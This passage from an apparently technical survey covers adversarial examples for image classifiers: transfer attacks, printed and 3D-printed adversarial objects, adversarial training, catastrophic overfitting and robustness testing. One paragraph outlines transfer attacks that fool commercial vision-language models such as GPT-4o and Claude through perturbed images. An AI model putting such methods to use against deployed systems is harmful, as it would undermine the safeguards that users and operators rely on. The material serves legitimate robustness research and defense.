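Researchers have since published more than a hundred transfer attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested them under common settings, with ε = 16/255 on the 0-to-1 scale and ten steps for iterative attacks. For most attacks, the source was a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. The test models were that network, seven other standard networks and five defenses. Wang and colleagues include the source in their averages, which flatters iterative attacks, so the third column below averages only the other 12 models:

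| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Other 12 models | One vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% | 11.9% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 75.7% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.4% | 90.6% |

FGSM still transfers better than plain BIM, but both are far behind newer attacks. MEF was the best attack that changes only how the gradient is computed. It searches for a region where the loss stays high for all neighbouring images, rather than a narrow peak that may exist only on the source model. OPS, the best of the attacks that transform the input, combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the image. It succeeded even on the vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the source model's.

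The comparison gives every attack the same number of steps, but attacks that sample many images at each step need more backward passes and therefore much more computation than BIM. The table doesn't show how the attacks would rank with equal computation.

Wang and colleagues also found that some progress in this field was illusory. Several newer gradient attacks transferred less well than an older one that was available as a baseline, and some papers had compared input-transformation attacks only with weaker attacks that don't transform the input.

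The choice of source model can also bias evaluations. Most tests use only undefended sources, which can make defended models look safer than they are. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers limited to undefended sources with attackers who can also use defended ones. In its game-theoretic model, the second group caused 3.73 times as much expected accuracy loss as the first on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as much on ImageNet.

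Adversarial images also transfer to commercial vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The weights of these models are secret, but an attacker can perturb a picture until freely available image encoders give it an embedding close to that of a different picture, then send the perturbed picture to the commercial model. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% for a transfer attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

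*ADVEDM* (2025) tests two attacks that make finer changes to what a model recognizes in a scene. Its black-box test used four open encoders as sources and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 as targets, with 100 photographs and ε = 16/255. Both attacks kept some of their effect, but their success rates were about 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker knew part of the target. Because these models answer in free text, the researchers must decide what counts as a success, and the rates aren't directly comparable with misclassification rates. The tests cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

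### Photographs of printed images

In every test so far, the target received the exact pixel values that the attack had produced. A robot or a phone gets its images from a camera, so an attacker can only place something in front of the camera. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether tiny perturbations in physical images survive being captured this way.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed pairs of original and adversarial images on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the page, and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the paper. Software located the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cropped each image to its original size. Inception v3, the network they had used to make the examples, then classified the results. They did not try to adapt the attacks to the camera.

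Their measure is the destruction rate. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, this is the share that the network classifies correctly again once they are printed and photographed. If an attack fools the network on 50 images and 20 of them regain the correct label in the photographs, the destruction rate is 40%.

For each attack and budget, Kurakin and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment with 102 images each. The average case used random images. The prefiltered case used images on which the attack had already worked especially well. The network had classified the original correctly, had left the true class out of its top five for the adversarial version, and had given the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker with the weights could make the same selection before printing anything. At ε = 16 on the 0-to-255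 scale, the top-1 results were:

| Attack | Destruction rate, average case | Destruction rate, prefiltered case | Accuracy on photographs of originals, average case | Accuracy on photographs of adversarial images, average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| BIM | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The attacks' ranking on photographed prints was the reverse of their ranking on digital images. The network classified 1% of the least-likely class images correctly in digital form and 60% after printing, only 11 points below its accuracy on photographs of the originals. FGSM lowered accuracy on the photographs by 43 points. Smaller perturbations survived less often, and even FGSM's destruction rate was 61.1% at ε = 2.

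Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer perturbations of the iterative attacks, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. Tests with simulated changes to 1,000 images support this explanation. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of least-likely class examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which alter neighbouring pixels differently, destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

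The prefiltered results surprised the researchers, because choosing the most convincing examples should help the attacker. It helped FGSM at all four budgets from 2 to 16, but the destruction rate rose for both iterative attacks at every budget. The samples are small (about 50 images for the 12.5% figure), though the pattern is too regular to be an accident of one batch of photographs.

A confident mistake seems more likely to survive printing and photographing if FGSM caused it than if an iterative attack did. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that an iterative attack often gains its last bit of confidence through delicate adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing ruin first. FGSM takes only one step and can't make such adjustments, so a confident mistake on an FGSM image is more likely to mean that the image lies well past the decision boundary, where a little blur won't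 restore the correct label.

Most of the experiment was white-box, but Kurakin and colleagues also tested both kinds of transfer together by showing printed images to a phone app that used a different network. The app recognized an original photograph of a washing machine but mislabelled its adversarial versions. They demonstrated this on a few images and did not measure a success rate.

### Objects that fool a classifier from many angles

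The photographs were nearly frontal views of flat paper, and the software straightened and cropped them before classification. A camera in ordinary use sees objects turned, tilted and at different distances. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, cite later tests in which standard adversarial examples stopped working under such changes. They dealt with the problem by building the changes into the attack, a method they call expectation over transformation:

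maximize over x′ the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting, and P is the probability that the network assigns to the target class after that transformation. The distance d measures the visible difference in a colour space that roughly matches human perception, and λ sets its weight. At each step, the attack samples several transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the average, so a change that helps from one angle but hurts from others mostly cancels out.

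For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to ±22.5°, scaling from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and brightness changes. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and tested each adversarial image under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, Inception v3 classified the transformed images as the target class 96.4% of the time. Causing a specific misclassification is harder than the goal in the photo experiment, where any wrong class counted.

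For solid objects, the attack changes the texture (the colour pattern on the surface). Once the angle and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered view is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient for the texture can be computed from the gradient for the view by matrix multiplication. Each step averages over 40 views and needs about 40 backward passes, compared with one for BIM. In simulations with ten objects and 20 targets per object, the network chose the target from 83.4% of random viewpoints.

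Athalye and colleagues then made two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, on a colour 3D printer. Because the printer reproduced colours poorly, they added camera noise and errors in the printed colours to the transformations. They took 100 photographs of each object from different viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59%. It classified the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

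Robustness to a wider range of transformations requires larger changes to the texture. Some of the patterns are noticeable, although people can still tell what the object is. The method gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range, and the printed results come from two objects and assume an attacker who knows the network's weights.

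## Training on fast attacks and the false robustness it produced

A natural defense against all of these attacks is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. L-BFGS was too slow to keep generating new examples as the weights changed, but generating them with FGSM only about doubles the training time.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

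J_adv = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇J), y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The researchers set α to 0.5, their first guess, and tried no other value because it worked well enough.

For a two-class linear classifier, the second term has a simple form. FGSM lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so with labels y of +1 and −1 the adversarial loss is

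log(1 + exp(ε · Σ|w_i| − y(w · x + b))).

In the four-input classifier above, the image had a logit of 1 and the attack could lower it by 2. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31 and the adversarial loss is log(1 + e) = 1.31. Training therefore favours small weights, much as weight decay does, but the pressure fades once the classifier's lead is far larger than the attacker can remove. (The published formula also multiplies ε · Σ|w_i| by the label, which would reward large weights on every negative example.)

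On MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy even on ordinary digits, reducing a maxout network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted, with a test error of 1.14%. With it, the error was 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in a fifth, an average of 0.782%.

Adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

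The adversarially trained network had an error of 19.6% on FGSM examples made on the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% on examples made with its own gradients. This hinted at a problem, because an attacker who knows a network's weights should do better than one who doesn't.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to Inception v3 on ImageNet, using 50 machines that each processed 32 images per update. In each group of 32, they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions made by a single step towards the least likely class, and gave these 0.3 times the weight of the others in the loss. Networks trained with one fixed ε resisted only that ε, so the researchers drew a new value between 0 and 16 (on the 0-to-255 scale) for each image.

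After about 150,000 updates, the network classified 77.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 78.4% after standard training. Its accuracy under attack depended on the number of steps:

| Attack | ε | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| One step, least likely class | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
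| Iterative, least likely class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| BIM | 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Under the one-step attack, the network lost only about four points of accuracy. Under the iterative attack with the same target and budget, it was almost as vulnerable as an undefended network, and under BIM it was slightly more vulnerable. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, reduced accuracy on ordinary images and gave no robustness. They suspected that the networks were too small.

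They still saw some protection against black-box attackers, because iterative examples transferred poorly between networks.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with ordinary FGSM instead, the results looked too good because the attack was helping the classifier. The network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. With the linear classifier for 3s and 7s, for example, the sign of FGSM's fixed pattern reveals the digit. A network that learns to recognize such patterns can use them to predict the label without recognizing the digit. Iterative attacks didn't cause label leaking, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

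The remedy is to attack without using the true label. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing it with the network's predicted label. For training, they recommend a step towards the least likely class or a random one. Training on predicted-label examples gave little protection. After 90,000 updates, accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 16 was 40.0%, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training and 72.2% after training on the least likely class.

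They also re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST classifier and found that it leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused.

Label leaking can't explain the failure against iterative attacks, because the network that scored 73.9% and 1.5% had trained on perturbations made without the true label.

### How a network can defeat the attack it trains on

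In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues traced the failure to the training objective. Adversarial training is meant to lower the loss at the worst point in the box around each image, but one-step training lowers it only at the point the one-step attack finds. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by changing its loss so that the attack finds a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

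Suppose, for example, that an image has one pixel, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit that the pixel brightens, except within 0.01 of its original value, where the loss falls by 1 per unit. FGSM with ε = 0.1 uses the slope at the original value and darkens the pixel, which lowers the loss by 0.08. Brightening the pixel by the same amount would have raised the loss by 0.08. The network therefore looks safe under FGSM even though the adversarial example still exists.

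This is a form of gradient masking, but unlike defensive distillation it doesn't shrink the gradients. In Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the average gradient was larger than in a standard Inception v3 (0.17 compared with 0.10), but it pointed in a direction unhelpful to the attacker. The one-step attack reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found on this network, compared with 19% on the standard one.

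If the misleading slopes exist only very close to the image, an attacker can avoid them by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' random-start FGSM does this:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

They set α to ε/2. The two moves add up to at most ε, and the attack still needs only one backward pass. In the one-pixel example, the random move shifts the pixel up or down by 0.05. The slope is positive at both points, so the attack correctly brightens the pixel.

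The table gives top-1 error rates on ImageNet for attacks towards the least likely class, with ε = 16/256 on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| One step from a random start | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

As expected, attacks on the standard network did more damage when they used its own weights, and two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step. Adversarial training reversed both results. Examples made on a different network did more damage than examples made on the network itself, and a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. This also weakens the case for adversarial training as a defense against black-box attackers, who could use one-step examples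 made on another network.

Training on random-start examples didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of such examples, but only 18.0% of those generated with 20-step PGD.

### Borrowing examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which makes one-step training examples on either the network in training or one of several pretrained networks, switching between them at random. The pretrained networks' weights stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken the examples made on them by changing its own gradients.

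They tested the result with 20 black-box attacks, generated on networks not used in training. Under the most damaging attack, a standard Inception-ResNet v2 had an error of 44.4%. Ordinary one-step adversarial training reduced this to 34.5%, and ensemble training to 27.0%. The ensemble-trained network had an error of 20.2% on unaltered images.

The method gives little protection against an attacker who knows the weights. Error rates under white-box iterative and random-start attacks were about the same as after ordinary one-step training. The gradients did become more informative, since two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step.

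### Training on PGD

Mądry and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by training on a stronger attack, PGD. Danskin's theorem supports this approach. If an attack finds the worst perturbation for an image and certain smoothness conditions hold, updating the weights with that perturbation held fixed will reduce the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLUs don't meet these conditions exactly, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but the loss on PGD examples still fell steadily during training.

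For CIFAR-10, they replaced every training image with a version made by seven PGD steps of size 2, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after standard training. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was much lower, at 45.8%, but its robustness didn't depend on confusing the attacker, as the earlier defense's had. Knowing the weights again helped the attacker, since seven-step PGD examples made on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%, while those made on a separately trained copy left it at 64.2%.

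Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does. Very small MNIST networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave the same answer for every image when trained on PGD examples. At large ε, training on FGSM examples gave no robustness to PGD at any network size they tried.

PGD training lost much of the speed that had made adversarial training practical. With seven attack steps and one weight update, it takes eight backward passes per image, four times as many as FGSM training.

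### One-step training returns

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training could work after all if each perturbation started at a random point anywhere in the box. Their version takes one sign step from that point and clips the result to ε. They compared several step sizes on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, on the 0-to-1 scale, and tested the networks with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts:

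| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

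Part of the speed came from general improvements in training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With these, a model reached 45% accuracy under PGD after 6 minutes of training. Mądry and colleagues' original code took about 83 hours on the same hardware.

Wong and colleagues conclude that their method is as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but was 4.6 points worse than PGD training with the same improvements.

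The robustness was real, at least on a small scale. For a small MNIST network, an exact search can prove whether any adversarial example exists in the box around an image, and gradient masking can't affect the proof. At ε = 0.1, the search proved 96.8% of test images safe after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Their random start can move each pixel by any amount up to ε, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' moves it by exactly ε/2. The step that follows is also twice as long. In ten MNIST runs, the older version's accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. The new version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation below one point.

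### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table result from a sudden collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network can gain robustness to PGD for many epochs and then lose all of it within one or two, while its accuracy on FGSM examples rises. They suggested running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy under the attack drops. With this check, the run without a random start avoided the collapse and reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

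Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one collapse during training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means the gradient has the same direction throughout the box, so FGSM's single step is optimal. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The network had become so nonlinear around each image that the gradient at one point was useless for predicting the loss elsewhere in the box.

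Depth isn't necessary, since a network with one layer of four filters collapsed in the same way. One of its filters had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small pixel-level noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disagreed with Wong and colleagues about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the network to more varied perturbations, since plain FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every pixel in their PGD training examples to +ε or −ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety made no difference.

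They argue that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on one side of their original value and move towards the other, so they end up less than ε away. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the typical change is about 7/255 per pixel, and the linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave almost the same robustness (45.35%) as FGSM with a random start (45.60%).

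The random start therefore only raises the perturbation size at which the collapse occurs. In their tests it worked up to ε = 9/255 and failed completely at 10/255. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255 but made training about three times slower than with FGSM, because the penalty requires derivatives of gradients.

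These results complicate the view that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable, because FGSM training can make a network far less linear around its training images and still leave it with no robustness.

### Accounts of the collapse from 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of the collapse. Before robustness disappears, a few training perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-pixel example. The paper proposes a penalty to discourage these abnormal examples.

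*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond in a fixed way to a trigger pattern. FGSM can perturb an image in only a limited range of directions, so its perturbations can act as the trigger. Kurakin and colleagues explain label leaking in a similar way.

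In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the weights every 100 batches instead of once per epoch. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly, and the averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

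Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, while robustness fell by about 70% to 77%. Because the loss changed so little, minimizing it did almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

Even a short iterative attack missed the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

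### Testing a defense

If a network can correctly classify 86.7% of FGSM images but no PGD images, high accuracy on FGSM images is weak evidence of robustness. Iterative attacks are better tests, but they also rely on gradients, and a defense can be designed to make gradients useless.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers who know the model's weights. Seven depended on unusable gradients, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated. They broke six of these defenses completely and the seventh partially.

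Some of these defenses process the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter its rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation gives a zero gradient for the image. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat its derivative as 1 in the backward pass. Because the rounded image is close to the original, the resulting gradient is accurate enough for an iterative attack.

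Other defenses transform the image at random, so a single gradient applies only to one random draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this, as it does for printed objects seen from different angles. A few defenses run an optimization loop on the input, whose many steps make gradients vanish or explode. To attack these, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the input in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

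After these attacks, six of the defenses had accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh had 55%. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), consistent with their own tests.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

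- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network showed the second and last of these signs under one-step attacks. Its accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% as ε rose from 2 to 16. But FGSM's success rate also levels off on undefended ImageNet networks, so the last sign can have other causes.

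A defense can also mask its gradients without showing any of the listed signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes treating the list as a conclusive test, particularly for defenses that add random noise inside the network.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack made strong testing more routine. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't have to choose step sizes, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores, so it works even when gradients are masked. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Croce and Hein tested most of the recently published defenses and found that many were less robust than reported,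 while PGD training held up.

AutoAttack can show that a network is vulnerable, but it can't prove that one is safe. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to rule out every attack, since an attacker needs only one that works.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods under the same conditions. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and allowed no extra data. They kept the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, which rescues many runs that later collapse. The table gives a selection of their results for ε = 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale:

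| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| SSAT | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 minutes |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
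| PGD with weight averaging | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

SSAT, LIET and NuAT are one-step methods. LIET (2025) removes label information that the network could otherwise exploit, and NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the original and perturbed images. Both came within half a point of the best PGD training and took less than half the time.

The ranking of training methods depends on the attack used to test them. LIET did better than PGD training with weight averaging against 50-step PGD, but slightly worse against AutoAttack. SSAT scored 13 points lower against AutoAttack than against 50-step PGD, so even a 50-step PGD test can make a network look much more robust than it is.

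Fast methods also remain unreliable. NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, while LIET reached 26.6% and PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9%. *SORA* (2026) groups the many attempted remedies by their main strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size during training.

Pan's remedy uses the averaged weights that survived the collapse. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with their running average and training continues. Pan combined this reset with a one-step method that penalizes differences between outputs for original and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.45%, which almost matched PGD training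 with weight averaging and took about half the time.

On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, slightly more than PGD training, but no reset occurred, so the gain came from the penalties. Pan notes that four successful runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check would not have detected the collapse.

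These results come from small networks and are not records. On ImageNet, the robustly trained network in Doldo and colleagues' PGD tests kept 58.15% accuracy. The best-known public ranking, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack but lets entrants choose the architecture and training data. Its leading entrants increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. Pan and Yao warn that so much generated data can weaken the separation between training and test images, which may inflate the measured robustness.
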